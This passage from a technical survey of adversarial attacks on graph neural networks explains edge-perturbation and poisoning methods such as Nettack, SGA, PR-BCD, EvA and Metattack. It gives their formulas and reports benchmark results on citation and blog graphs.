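A target's degree matters much more when every target has the same limit on edge changes. On Polblogs, FGA's success rate against the best-connected blogs was about half its rate against randomly chosen ones.

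When Chen and colleagues let FGA change any edge in the graph, it needed only 2.5 edges on Cora. The most damaging change is therefore sometimes to an edge that isn't connected to the target. When they barred FGA from changing the target's own edges, it still succeeded against 88% of random targets on Cora within 20 changes, but against only 26% on Polblogs.

FGA's lead over Nettack conflicts with the 2018 results, in which the gradient-based FGSM was weaker than Nettack on every graph. FGA's surrogate has the same architecture as the model in the table, which may explain part of the lead. Against GraRep, which works quite differently from a GCN, FGA needed 5.6 edges on Cora and Nettack needed 5.9. Nettack did better in later tests. *GOttack* (Alom, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) compared the attacks on five graphs and three GNNs, with one changed edge per target, and Nettack fooled more targets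 than FGA in 13 of the 15 combinations. Nettack was also slightly ahead in at least one set of one-edge results from Ngo and colleagues (2026).

Gradients can be misleading because they measure the effect of a tiny change, while adding an edge changes its value from 0 to 1. When Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against the actual changes in loss, the two often differed widely and sometimes had opposite signs. Nettack avoids this problem by computing the surrogate's exact loss after each possible change.

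*Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019) keeps the gradients but accumulates them along a path. For a model output or loss $F$, an input $x$ and a starting point $x'$, the integrated gradient of entry $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \alpha (x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at several points between $x'$ and $x$. If only one edge varied along the path, the integral would equal the exact effect of changing that edge. When many entries vary together, the integral assigns each one a share of the total effect. This method accounts for the whole step from 0 to 1, but it requires several gradient computations instead of one.

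### Searching only near the target

FGA needs a gradient for every pair of nodes, and Nettack considers every node as a possible new neighbour, so both require a lot of computation on large graphs. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2020) introduced SGA, an attack with a smaller search. SGA uses the same linear surrogate as Nettack but keeps only the part of the graph within two edges of the target, because a two-layer GCN's prediction for a node depends only on the graph within that distance.

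Within that subgraph, the attacker could do little except delete edges, so SGA also considers new neighbours from outside it. It finds the wrong class to which the surrogate assigns the highest probability, computes gradients for possible edges between the target and nodes of that class, and keeps one node for each change the budget allows. After each flip, it adds to the subgraph any nodes that are now within two edges of the target and recomputes the gradients.

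SGA also divides the surrogate's scores by 5 before softmax, because Li and colleagues found that the surrogate's probabilities were so extreme that they rounded to 0 and 1, which made the gradients vanish. The division shrinks every gradient of the difference between two log-probabilities by the same factor, so in exact arithmetic it would not change which edge SGA picks. The benefit must therefore come from avoiding rounding errors.

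On PubMed, SGA took 0.02 seconds to attack one target directly, while Nettack took 39.5 seconds. On Reddit, a graph of 232,965 nodes and 11.7 million edges, SGA took about 12 seconds, and Nettack was too slow to finish.

Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 random test nodes per graph. For each target, they changed only edges, at most as many as the target's degree, and then retrained the models. In their influencer attacks, all the target's neighbours were attacker nodes. The table gives the percentage of targets that the models still classified correctly. GraphSAGE is a GNN for inductive learning that Hamilton and colleagues introduced in 2017.

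| Graph | Model | No attack | Nettack, direct | SGA, direct | Nettack, influencer | SGA, influencer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 83.5% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 56.4% | 56.2% |
| Cora | GraphSAGE | 82.0% | 27.2% | 25.8% | 63.5% | 62.8% |
| PubMed | GCN | 86.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 72.0% | 70.7% |
| PubMed | GraphSAGE | 86.1% | 32.4% | 30.6% | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| Reddit | GCN | 93.6% | did not finish | 5.4% | did not finish | 83.6% |

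Ignoring nearly all of the graph did not weaken the attack, which suggests that the distant nodes Nettack searches are mostly useless to it. The results also confirm that changing edges alone is enough to make a GCN misclassify a node, on a less selective sample of targets than the 2018 one. GraphSAGE was more resistant. Li and colleagues think this is because it keeps a node's own information separate from its neighbours', so false neighbours cannot dilute the target's own words.

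### Finding the smallest successful change

Nettack, FGA and SGA normally use a budget of edge changes set in advance, which may be too small for one target and far larger than another requires. In *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024) instead look for the fewest edge changes that cause a misclassification. Their attack, MiBTack, assumes full access to a trained GNN and changes only edges connected to the target.

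MiBTack gives every possible edge flip a value between 0 and 1 and uses the gradient to adjust all the values at once. For a budget of $\Delta$, it subtracts the $(\Delta+1)$-th largest value from all of them and sets negative results to zero, which leaves at most $\Delta$ flips with nonzero values. It then applies these flips in full. MiBTack lowers the budget if the model misclassifies the target and raises it otherwise, so the search moves back and forth between success and failure in smaller and smaller steps. Unlike a greedy attack, it can drop a flip that seemed useful earlier.

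Zhang and colleagues compared the number of edges that different methods needed to attack 250 random test nodes. These are the results for a GCN on Cora, with its weights held fixed:

| How the attacker chooses edges | Total for 250 targets | Average per target |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 10,349 | 41.4 |
| Random, deleting edges within the class and adding edges to other classes | 4,057 | 16.2 |
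| The same, with all additions going to one wrong class | 1,171 | 4.7 |
| FGA | 384 | 1.5 |
| Nettack | 357 | 1.4 |
| MiBTack | 330 | 1.3 |

Crossing class boundaries cuts the number of edges needed by more than half. Concentrating on a single wrong class reduces it by another factor of 3.5, and choosing the right nodes within that class reduces it by about the same factor again. The averages may slightly understate the effort required, since a random sample probably includes nodes that the GCN already misclassified.

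MiBTack's advantage over greedy methods was small against a GCN, and on Citeseer it needed six more edges in total than Nettack. Its advantage was larger against APPNP, a GNN that mixes information over longer distances and retains more of each node's own features. On Cora, MiBTack needed 507 edges to attack APPNP, while FGA and Nettack each needed about 680.

The minimum number of edges that must be changed to misclassify a node also measures that node's robustness. On Cora and Citeseer, this number tended to rise with degree, but for many nodes it was less than half their degree. In the averaging example, no attacker could succeed with so few changes. The difference is presumably because some targets have weak margins and some false neighbours have extreme scores.

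A change that barely succeeds against one model may fail against another. MiBTack can reduce this risk by continuing to change edges until the wrong class leads by a chosen margin. With larger margins, accuracy on the target nodes after retraining fell close to zero on Cora and Citeseer, though the attack changed more edges.

The attacks transferred less well to defended models. One defence, JacGCN, removes edges between nodes that have few features in common, which are often the cross-class edges that attackers add. On Cora, edges that made a GCN misclassify every target left JacGCN about 70% accurate. When Zhang and colleagues restricted MiBTack to edges that the filter would keep, accuracy dropped sharply again, and the attack needed only a few more edges.

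### Choosing neighbours by their position

Alom and colleagues' GOttack method narrows the search using only the graph's structure. The 30 patterns that two to five connected nodes can form contain 73 distinct positions, called orbits. GOttack counts how often each node occupies each orbit and records the node's two most frequent orbits.

Alom and colleagues focus on nodes whose two most frequent orbits are 15 and 18. Orbit 15 is the end of a chain of five nodes, and orbit 18 is another outlying position, three edges from the far end of its pattern. GOttack scores only edges between the target and these nodes, using Nettack's linear surrogate, and picks the best. On average, about 23% of nodes are candidates.

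They reason that outlying nodes are far from most targets and that, under homophily, distant nodes tend to belong to other classes. The measured effect is small. GOttack's changes shortened the average path from a target to nodes of other classes by 0.03 edges, and to nodes of its own class by 0.02. Degree may also be part of the explanation, because a node with a single edge can only occupy the end of a pattern, and a GCN gives more weight to low-degree neighbours.

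The idea came from examining which nodes existing attacks choose. The next table shows how often Nettack's first change involved one of these outlying nodes:

| Graph | Share of all nodes | Share of Nettack's first changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 24.0% | 77.0% |
| Citeseer | 22.0% | 51.6% |
| Polblogs | 9.4% | 97.5% |
| PubMed | 20.1% | 25.0% |
| BlogCatalog | 3.3% | 2.5% |

The pattern is striking on the first three graphs, weak on PubMed and absent on BlogCatalog, a heterophilous network of blogs. Alom and colleagues call the strategy universal, which these figures do not support. (On BlogCatalog, the share did rise to 22.5% for Nettack's second change.)

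GOttack's advantage in effectiveness is also modest. With one changed edge and retraining, the paper reports overall misclassification rates of 52.08% for GOttack and 47.02% for Nettack, which are medians across 15 combinations of graph and model. SGA is slightly ahead when the same results are averaged, at 46.3%, compared with 45.9% for GOttack and 44.8% for Nettack. With budgets from one to five edges, GOttack averaged 58%, one percentage point above SGA and PR-BCD.

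GOttack's main benefit is its speed compared with Nettack. On BlogCatalog, GOttack took 512 seconds and Nettack took 917, although FGA and SGA were faster than both. But on PubMed, GOttack and Nettack each took about 245 seconds, while SGA took 68.

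## Changing edges to misclassify many nodes of a trained model

In a global attack, many nodes share one budget, so the attacker has to choose which nodes to attack as well as which edges to change. The attacks in this section take a trained model and leave its weights $\theta$ fixed. If $T$ is the set of attacked nodes, usually the test nodes, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{A'} \; \sum_{i \in T} \mathbb{1}\left[f_\theta(A', X)_i \neq y_i\right] \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \leq \Delta$$

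If the graph never changes, saving the model's predictions would defeat any such attack, so these experiments mainly measure how sensitive an ordinary GNN is to false edges.

Planning a separate attack on each node would waste changes, because one added edge between two test papers on different topics gives both a false neighbour. Some nodes also take far fewer changes to fool than others. In the simplified averaging example, a paper with $d$ neighbours needs $d+2$ false ones, so 30 changes could fool ten papers with one neighbour each, or a single paper with 28.

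An attacker cannot try every combination of edge changes. Cora-ML has 3,946,645 pairs of nodes, and a budget of 5% of its edges allows 399 changes. The number of ways to choose 399 pairs has more than 1,700 digits. Practical attacks are therefore approximations, and a better attack may always exist. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) so treat the accuracy remaining after an attack as an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

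### Flipping edges by fractions

*Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) made the problem manageable by allowing partial flips. The attack gives every pair of nodes a value $s$ between 0 and 1, then adds an edge of weight $s$ if the pair has none, or lowers the existing edge's weight to $1-s$. A GCN can process fractional weights, so the attacker can compute how a loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes with each $s$. The loss has to be a smooth substitute for the number of misclassified nodes, because a tiny change in an edge's weight usually leaves that number the same.

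The method is projected gradient descent (PGD). In each round, the attacker moves all the values in the direction that increases the loss, then adjusts them to fit the budget:

$$a = s + \eta \, \nabla_s \mathcal{L}, \qquad s_i \leftarrow \min\left(1, \max(0, a_i - \mu)\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. If the values already sum to at most $\Delta$ after clipping to $[0, 1]$, then $\mu = 0$. Otherwise $\mu$ is the number that makes the clipped values sum to exactly $\Delta$. This projection gives the closest set of values that the budget allows.

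Suppose three pairs have values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 after the gradient step, and the budget is 1. The values add up to 1.7, which is 0.7 over the budget. Subtracting $\mu = 0.25$ from each gives 0.65, 0.35 and −0.05, and clipping the last value to 0 makes the total 1. Subtracting a third of the excess from each would leave a total of 1.03, because the last value would be negative and clipping would raise it to 0. With millions of pairs, a program finds $\mu$ by bisection. It tries a value, checks whether the total after clipping is too high or too low, and halves the remaining range.

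The projection makes pairs compete. A pair keeps its value only if its gradient keeps outweighing the subtraction, so most values fall to zero.

After 200 rounds, the attacker has to turn the fractions back into whole flips. Xu and colleagues treat each fraction as the probability of flipping that pair and draw the flips at random. In the example, a draw flips only the first pair 42% of the time, only the second 12%, neither 23% and both 23%. The average is one flip, but draws that flip both pairs exceed the budget. The attacker therefore makes 20 draws and keeps the most damaging one within the budget.

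Xu and colleagues attacked a GCN on Cora and Citeseer with a budget of 5% of the edges, or about 271 changes on Cora. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test nodes that the GCN misclassified, averaged over five splits. DICE deletes random edges within classes and adds random edges between them. The greedy attack adds or deletes one edge at a time, using gradients to choose each change.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer |
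|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| DICE | 18.9% | 29.8% |
| Metattack (designed for poisoning) | 22.7% | 31.2% |
| Greedy | 25.2% | 34.6% |
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| PGD, Carlini–Wagner loss | 27.8% | 37.1% |

Random cross-class edges did almost nothing, because 271 changes spread over 2,708 papers is one for every ten papers. PGD did more than ten times as much damage on Cora with the same number of changes. It also beat the greedy attack on both graphs, which may be because it can lower a value again when a better pair turns up. The rates are not quite ordinary error rates, since Xu and colleagues compared the GCN's predictions with labels predicted by a separately trained model. (They also designed a min-max version that retrains the model during the attack, which makes it a poisoning method.)

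### Searching random blocks of node pairs

PGD needs a value and a gradient for every pair of nodes, including all the pairs without an edge. Doubling the number of nodes therefore roughly quadruples the memory. Geisler and colleagues calculated how much space a graph takes up as a full matrix and as a list of its existing edges:

| Graph | Nodes | Full matrix | List of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,800 | 36 MB | 0.2 MB |
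| PubMed | 19,700 | 1.6 GB | 1.8 MB |
| arXiv | 169,300 | 115 GB | 23 MB |
| Products | 2.4 million | 24 TB | 2.5 GB |

An attack has to store several quantities of this size, so even PubMed required about 20 GB.

The attacker will flip only a small fraction of the pairs, and Geisler and colleagues used this to reduce the memory. Their attack, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), considers only a random block of $b$ pairs at a time:

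1. Draw $b$ pairs at random and set their values to 0.
2. Compute the gradient for these pairs only, take a step and project the values onto the budget, as in PGD.
3. Discard the pairs whose values are 0 and draw new ones to replace them. If more than half of the values are above 0, discard the lowest ones as well, so that half of the block is new.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, then stop drawing new pairs and fine-tune the values in the final block.
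5. Draw whole flips at random, as in PGD.

PR-BCD keeps promising node pairs in the block and replaces the rest with new candidates. Apart from what the model itself requires, memory grows with the block size $b$ instead of with the square of the number of nodes. On the arXiv graph, training a GNN and running 500 rounds of PR-BCD took less than two minutes in total.

On a large graph, the attack never tests most of the node pairs. The arXiv graph has about 14 billion pairs, and 500 non-overlapping blocks of 3 million would cover only about a tenth of them. Geisler and colleagues argue that an effective attack does not have to test every edge, presumably because many false edges do similar damage. On small graphs, PR-BCD matched PGD over a wide range of block sizes. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, although more rounds could partly make up for a small block.

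GR-BCD is a greedy version. In each round it flips the pairs in its block with the largest gradients, at a pace that uses up the budget by the last round. It makes whole flips, so it needs no random draw at the end, and its block can be smaller than the budget.

On Cora-ML, both methods were at least as strong as PGD. With a budget of 10% of the edges, a GCN's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 66.2% under PGD, 64.5% under PR-BCD and 62.2% under GR-BCD. On Products, a graph too large for PGD, changing about 2% of the edges (more than a million) lowered accuracy to below 60%, roughly the accuracy of a neural network that ignores the edges.

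PR-BCD can also attack a single node. Geisler and colleagues compared it with SGA, which searches near the target using a linear surrogate, and limited both attacks to half as many edge changes as the target had edges. On Cora-ML, PR-BCD fooled a trained GCN on 65% of targets and SGA on 51%. After retraining, the figures were 79% and 64%. PR-BCD had the advantage of using the GCN's own gradients, but at this budget it also beat SGA when both attacked the linear model that SGA uses as its surrogate.

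### Spending the budget on the right nodes

Xu and colleagues' PGD attack used two losses from work on images. The more common is cross-entropy, $-\ln Z_{i,y_i}$ for node $i$. It works well against a single node, because making the true class less probable eventually causes a misclassification. But when many nodes share a budget of edge changes, the loss directs changes to the wrong nodes.

Lowering the pre-softmax score of a node's true class raises the cross-entropy at a rate of $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for that class. The rate is highest when $p$ is close to 0, where the model already misclassifies the node.

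Geisler and colleagues recommend the tanh-margin loss instead:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i \in T} \tanh\left( \max_{c \neq y_i} z_{ic} - z_{i y_i} \right)$$

The expression in brackets is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the true class's score. The tanh function is steep around zero and levels off at −1 and 1, so the loss is most sensitive to nodes that are close to changing class. The next table, calculated for a two-class task, shows how fast each loss rises as the true class's score falls.

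| Node | Probability of true class | Cross-entropy | Tanh-margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already misclassified | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Narrowly correct | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| Confidently correct | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

If one node is misclassified, with probability 0.05 on its true class, and another is narrowly correct, with probability 0.55, an attacker who follows cross-entropy gives the first node twice as much weight as the second. Lowering the first node's probability to 0.01 adds 1.61 to the cross-entropy without causing a new error, while lowering the second's to 0.45 adds only 0.20 but changes the prediction. The tanh-margin loss gives the second node nearly ninety times as much weight as the first.

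Geisler and colleagues observed this waste in practice. When they used cross-entropy to attack a one-layer GCN on PubMed with a budget of 1% of the edges, much of the budget went to nodes that the model had already misclassified. In some attacks, the loss kept rising while accuracy recovered almost to its original level.

One remedy is to leave misclassified nodes out of the loss. This masked cross-entropy worked well for a greedy attack on PubMed, where accuracy fell about twice as far as with ordinary cross-entropy. It hardly helped with PGD because of the projection. Once a node is misclassified, the flips responsible no longer receive any gradient, but the projection still subtracts $\mu$ from them in every round. In the earlier example, a value of 0.65 would drop to 0.40 after one more subtraction of 0.25. Eventually the flips become too weak to keep the node misclassified, and the cycle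 repeats.

Xu and colleagues also used the Carlini–Wagner loss, which has the same problem because it too stops rewarding the attacker once a node is misclassified. In the form that Geisler and colleagues analyse, it also rewards progress equally on all correctly classified nodes, however confident the model is. At worst, the attacker could use the whole budget to weaken confident predictions without changing any of them.

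The tanh-margin loss avoids the cycle because its slope is still substantial just past the decision boundary. The slope is 0.42 when the wrong class leads by 1 and 0.07 when it leads by 2. The attack therefore pushes each node safely into the wrong class before moving on to other nodes.

### Adding a limit for each node

Gosch and colleagues' LR-BCD enforces its limit for each node by changing how PR-BCD selects flips. It sorts the candidate pairs by value and goes down the list, accepting a flip only if both nodes are still within their limits. It stops when it has used the global budget.

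Suppose the best candidates are $a$–$x$ with a value of 0.9, $a$–$y$ with 0.8 and $b$–$y$ with 0.3. The global budget is two changes, and each node may have only one. LR-BCD accepts $a$–$x$, skips $a$–$y$ because $a$ has reached its limit, and accepts $b$–$y$. Without the local limits, the attacker would make both changes at $a$.

This selection is a heuristic. Accepting the most valuable flip can rule out two others that would do more damage together, and the procedure never revisits earlier choices.

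### The case against gradients

Akhondzadeh and colleagues argue that gradient-based attacks are still far from optimal. One of their objections, which also applies to attacks on single nodes, is that a gradient can misjudge the effect of fully adding or removing an edge. PR-BCD reduces this problem by taking many small steps, but it still evaluates graphs with fractional edges, which cannot exist.

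They also object that a gradient scores each pair separately. Suppose an attacker could link target $t$ to a paper $u$ whose words favour no topic, and link $u$ to several papers on a wrong topic. The link from $t$ to $u$ has little effect by itself. The links from $u$ to the other papers don't affect a two-layer GCN's prediction for $t$ unless $u$ is linked to $t$, so their gradients for $t$ are zero on the clean graph. Together, the links put the wrong-topic papers within two edges of $t$, where they can affect its prediction.

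Akhondzadeh and colleagues looked for such interactions on Cora-ML by picking a node, sampling pairs of possible flips at that node, and comparing the effect of each flip alone with the effect of both. For every node, they found several cases in which the gradient pointed the wrong way, or in which two flips together moved the loss in the opposite direction from each flip alone. They did not report what share of all flips behaved this way, so their results show that the problem exists but not how much it reduces the damage an attacker can do.

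Another objection to gradient attacks is that they require access to the model's internals and a smooth substitute for accuracy. A defence can also make the gradients uninformative without making the model more robust, so a failed gradient attack may give a false sense of security.

### Evolving a set of edges

Akhondzadeh and colleagues' genetic algorithm, EvA, represents each candidate attack as a list of $\Delta$ node pairs to flip, so every candidate stays within the budget. The list's size depends on the number of changes rather than the number of possible edges.

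In the standard settings, EvA keeps a population of 1,024 lists and improves it for 500 generations. To choose a parent, it draws two lists at random and takes the one that lowers the model's accuracy more. It then cuts two parents at the same places and joins alternate pieces. With one cut in the middle, parents $(e_1, e_2, e_3, e_4)$ and $(f_1, f_2, f_3, f_4)$ produce $(e_1, e_2, f_3, f_4)$, though EvA normally makes 30 cuts. Finally, each pair in the new list has a 1% chance of being replaced with a random one. Because EvA scores whole lists, flips that work well together can survive even if none of them is useful alone.

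Using accuracy as the score accounts for much of the improvement over earlier genetic attacks. In an inductive test on Cora-ML with a budget of 10%, EvA reduced a GCN's accuracy to 42.0%. With cross-entropy as the score and the same rule for random replacements, accuracy fell only to 68.8%.

For local limits, EvA uses a selection step like LR-BCD's but ranks each flip by how often it appears in the current population, since a flip that has spread to many lists has probably helped them survive.

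To attack a single target, EvA uses the tanh-margin loss instead of accuracy, which cannot guide the search in this case. PR-BCD did better in tests when the attacker could change only one edge, and EvA did better with two or more. With up to ten changes on Cora-ML, PR-BCD failed on 16 targets and EvA failed on two. This fits the argument about interactions between changes, which cannot arise when there is only one change.

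### EvA on a fixed graph

The next table shows a GCN's accuracy after each attack in Akhondzadeh and colleagues' transductive comparison on Cora-ML. The budget is a share of the edges attached to the attacked nodes. If those nodes are the usual tenth of the papers, a 5% budget allows roughly 80 changes.

| Budget | LR-BCD | PR-BCD | EvA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.9% | 79.5% | 77.4% |
| 2% | 77.7% | 77.3% | 74.1% |
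| 5% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 65.7% |
| 10% | 65.8% | 65.5% | 60.5% |
| 15% | 60.8% | 60.5% | 58.7% |
| 20% | 56.9% | 56.1% | 57.4% |

EvA's lead over PR-BCD peaked at about six percentage points with a 5% budget, then shrank. At 20%, PR-BCD was slightly ahead, though the difference was within the reported uncertainty. EvA may have gained so little from the larger budgets because longer lists of edge changes are harder to search in the same number of generations. Its lead was much larger in the inductive test, where a 10% budget reduced the GCN's accuracy to 42.0% under EvA and 58.5% under PR-BCD.

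The pattern in the transductive test was similar for GPRGNN, the GNN that learns how much to rely on edges. But the reported uncertainty reached 10 to 16 points at the larger budgets, so those results don't show how the attacks rank.

LR-BCD did almost as much damage as PR-BCD at every budget in the table. The gap was smaller than in Gosch and colleagues' inductive tests.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues describe EvA as consistently better than LR-BCD under local limits, but their inductive results on PubMed include exceptions. With a 20% budget, LR-BCD reduced a GCN's accuracy to 54.1%, while the version of EvA with local limits reduced it only to 60.5%.

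With a 10% budget, both EvA and PR-BCD made most of their changes at nodes with few edges, but EvA made more changes than PR-BCD at well-connected nodes and at nodes with large margins. A greedy attacker would tend to avoid these nodes because they take too many edge changes to misclassify.

### The cost in model evaluations

With 1,024 lists and 500 generations, EvA evaluates the model on about 512,000 altered graphs. Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran PR-BCD for about 600 rounds, each with one prediction and one gradient computation. They acknowledge that the number of evaluations EvA needs may be unrealistic in some settings.

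To save time, EvA can join many altered graphs into one large graph with no edges between the copies, so a single run of the model evaluates them all. On PubMed, EvA produced results comparable to PR-BCD's in under a minute and improved with more time or memory. PR-BCD barely improved with larger blocks or more rounds, which suggests that it was stuck in a local optimum.

Large graphs are harder for EvA because the number of possible edges grows quickly with the number of nodes. Akhondzadeh and colleagues therefore split the attacked nodes into groups and attack one group at a time, giving each a share of the budget and keeping the changes from earlier groups. On arXiv with a 10% budget, this reduced accuracy to 47.6%, compared with 63.5% when EvA attacked all the nodes at once. The same strategy also improved gradient attacks, so part of PR-BCD's weakness on large graphs comes from searching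 for all the changes together rather than from using gradients.

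## Poisoning the edges so that training fails

Nettack, PGD and EvA choose edges that corrupt the neighborhood information used to classify nodes. They hold the model's weights fixed, so they don't account for the damage false edges can do to training. Metattack, the global poisoning attack of Zügner and Günnemann, accounts for both effects by estimating how each edge would affect the model that training produces.

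Metattack adapts a technique for tuning hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training starts, such as the step size. The technique differentiates the final loss with respect to a hyperparameter, then adjusts that hyperparameter to reduce the loss. Metattack treats the graph as the hyperparameter and adjusts it to increase the loss.

### Differentiating through training

Training starts from random weights $\theta_0$ and repeats the step

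$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta_t, A)$$

where $L$ is the training loss and $\alpha$ is the step size. Every step uses the adjacency matrix $A$, so the final weights $\theta_T$ depend on it. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss that the attacker wants to raise, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dA} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_T} \cdot \frac{d\theta_T}{dA}$$

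The meta-gradient is the sum of two terms. The first is the effect of an edge on the predictions when the weights stay the same, which is the only term an evasion attack uses. The second is the effect of the edge on the weights. To compute the second term, a program stores the whole training run and works backwards through it one step at a time.

A toy example, not taken from the paper, shows what the second term adds. A model has one weight $\theta$, and the attacker controls one number $a$ in the training data. The training loss is $(\theta a - 1)^2/2$. Training starts at $\theta = 0$, where the loss has slope $-a$, and takes one gradient descent step with learning rate 0.5, so it ends at $\theta = 0.5a$.

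The test loss is $(\theta - 1)^2/2$, which does not contain $a$. An attacker who holds $\theta$ fixed therefore gets a derivative of zero and concludes that changing $a$ is useless. Differentiating through the training step gives $(\theta - 1) \times 0.5$, which is −0.25 at $a = 1$, so lowering $a$ will raise the test loss. If the attacker sets $a$ to 0, the weight stays at 0 and the test loss rises from 0.125 to 0.5, an increase of 0.375 rather than the 0.25 estimated from the derivative. Meta-gradients, like ordinary gradients, can therefore give inaccurate estimates for whole flips.

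Metattack uses the same linear surrogate as Nettack and repeats four steps until the budget runs out:

1. Train the surrogate on the current graph for 100 steps, from a random start.
2. Compute the meta-gradient for every pair of nodes.
3. Reverse its sign for pairs that already have an edge, because the attacker can only delete those.
4. Flip the pair with the highest score, provided that the flip passes Nettack's degree test and leaves no node without edges.

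With a budget of 5% of the edges in Cora-ML, this takes 399 training runs, one for each flip.

### Two substitutes for the test loss

The attacker wants errors on the unlabelled nodes but does not know their classes, so Zügner and Günnemann tried two substitutes for the loss on those nodes.

The first version, Meta-Train, raises the loss on the labelled nodes, because a model that cannot fit its training data will probably do badly on other nodes. An overfitted model, however, can match every training label and still predict badly. Meta-Train therefore does not favour edge changes that ruin predictions on the other nodes but leave the fit intact.

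The second version, Meta-Self, first trains the surrogate on the clean graph and uses it to predict a class for every unlabelled node. The attacker then treats these predictions as correct and raises the loss on those nodes. The attacker uses the predictions only to compute this loss. In each training run, the surrogate still learns from the real labels alone, as the victim's model will.

Meta-Self depends on transductive learning. To compute the loss on a test node, the attacker needs the node's features and edges, which a fixed graph contains before training begins. If the model had to classify papers published next year, the attacker could not compute that loss. The attacker could only damage predictions for existing papers and hope that the damage carried over to the new ones.

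### Cheaper meta-gradients

The exact meta-gradient takes a lot of memory and computation because the program has to store the weights from all 100 steps and compute second derivatives. The simplest shortcut, called first-order, is to train the surrogate and then drop the second term of the formula.

Zügner and Günnemann also adapted a less drastic shortcut. It adds up ordinary gradients along the whole training run, treating the weights at each step as constants:

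$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dA} \approx \sum_{t} \Big[ \lambda \, \nabla_A L(\theta_t, A) + (1-\lambda) \, \nabla_A L_{\text{self}}(\theta_t, A) \Big]$$

Here $L_{\text{self}}$ is the loss on the predicted classes, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two objectives. An edge scores highly if it raises the loss at many points during training. The program can discard each set of weights after using it, but it must still store a value for every pair of nodes. Without further memory savings, an ordinary graphics card can handle about 20,000 nodes with either method.

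### How much damage Metattack does

In the experiments, 10% of the nodes had labels. The researchers attacked five random splits of each graph and trained every victim model ten times on each poisoned graph. The table gives the percentage of unlabelled nodes that a GCN misclassified. DICE, the random baseline, had access to all the true labels, as did the version of Metattack in the last row, which no real attacker could run.

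| Attack | Cora-ML, 5% | Cora-ML, 10% | Citeseer, 5% | Citeseer, 10% | Polblogs, 5% | Polblogs, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 16.6 | 28.5 | 28.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| DICE | 18.0 | 19.5 | 28.9 | 29.7 | 11.2 | 14.4 |
| First-order | 17.2 | 17.6 | 28.3 | 28.2 | 7.8 | 7.7 |
| Summed gradients, training loss | 21.8 | 28.1 | 31.9 | 34.3 | 11.9 | 12.8 |
| Summed gradients, both losses | 20.7 | 24.6 | 28.6 | 29.1 | 19.8 | 22.7 |
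| Meta-Train | 22.0 | 37.3 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 16.3 | 28.7 |
| Meta-Self | 24.5 | 34.5 | 34.6 | 38.6 | 22.5 | 26.1 |
| Metattack with true labels | 21.0 | 34.8 | 34.2 | 40.1 | 25.6 | 28.9 |

Meta-Self was the strongest realistic attack on all three graphs at 5%. At 10%, Meta-Train overtook it on Cora-ML and Polblogs, so neither objective is always better. Using the true labels helped surprisingly little, and on Cora-ML at 5% it gave a weaker attack than Meta-Self, so mistakes in the predicted classes evidently don't limit Meta-Self much.

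The first-order attack did less damage than random DICE on every graph, which shows how much the attack depends on the path the model's weights take during training. Summing gradients along that path recovered much of the attack's lost strength, but the best objective varied from graph to graph.

Training the surrogate for fewer steps also saves time. At a 5% budget, Meta-Self with 10 steps instead of 100 caused more GCN errors than the full version on Cora-ML (29.7%) but fewer on Polblogs (17.4%).

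Small budgets had little effect on the citation graphs. With 1% of the edges, Meta-Self raised the GCN's error rate by 0.4 percentage points on Cora-ML and 0.7 on Citeseer. On PubMed, the researchers ran only the summed-gradient version, and changing 5% of the edges raised the error rate from 13.8% to 16.4%, compared with 15.3% for DICE.

The results for DeepWalk were erratic. On Polblogs, Meta-Self at 5% raised DeepWalk's error rate from 5.3% to 59.0%, worse than guessing between the two classes. On Citeseer, the same attack had no effect on DeepWalk, while DICE raised its error rate by four points.

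### What goes wrong inside the model

Zügner and Günnemann tested how much of the damage from poisoning comes through the learned weights and how much through the graph used for prediction. They poisoned 25% of the edges in Cora-ML, trained on both the clean and the poisoned graph, and tested each set of weights on both graphs. The weights learned from the clean graph were at least 83% accurate on either graph. The weights learned from the poisoned graph were right about half the time at best, even on the clean graph. Restoring the original edges after training would therefore not have fixed the model without retraining.

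Xu and colleagues found a less extreme split with a smaller budget. On Cora, they used Meta-Self to change 5% of the edges. This raised a GCN's error rate from 18.2% to 22.7% with weights trained on the clean graph, and to 29.6% after retraining on the altered graph. About two fifths of the increase therefore required no change to the weights.

On Citeseer, Zügner and Günnemann also compared the poisoned models with logistic regression, a simple classifier that used only the words in each paper and ignored the citations. A GCN trained on the clean graph beat logistic regression, but after the attacker changed 5% of the edges, fewer than 200, both the GCN and CLN did worse than logistic regression.

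Most of Metattack's changes follow the pattern that homophily predicts. These are the shares for Meta-Self on Cora-ML:

| Change | Nodes of the same class | Nodes of different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Edge added | 9.4% | 71.4% |
| Edge deleted | 15.3% | 3.9% |

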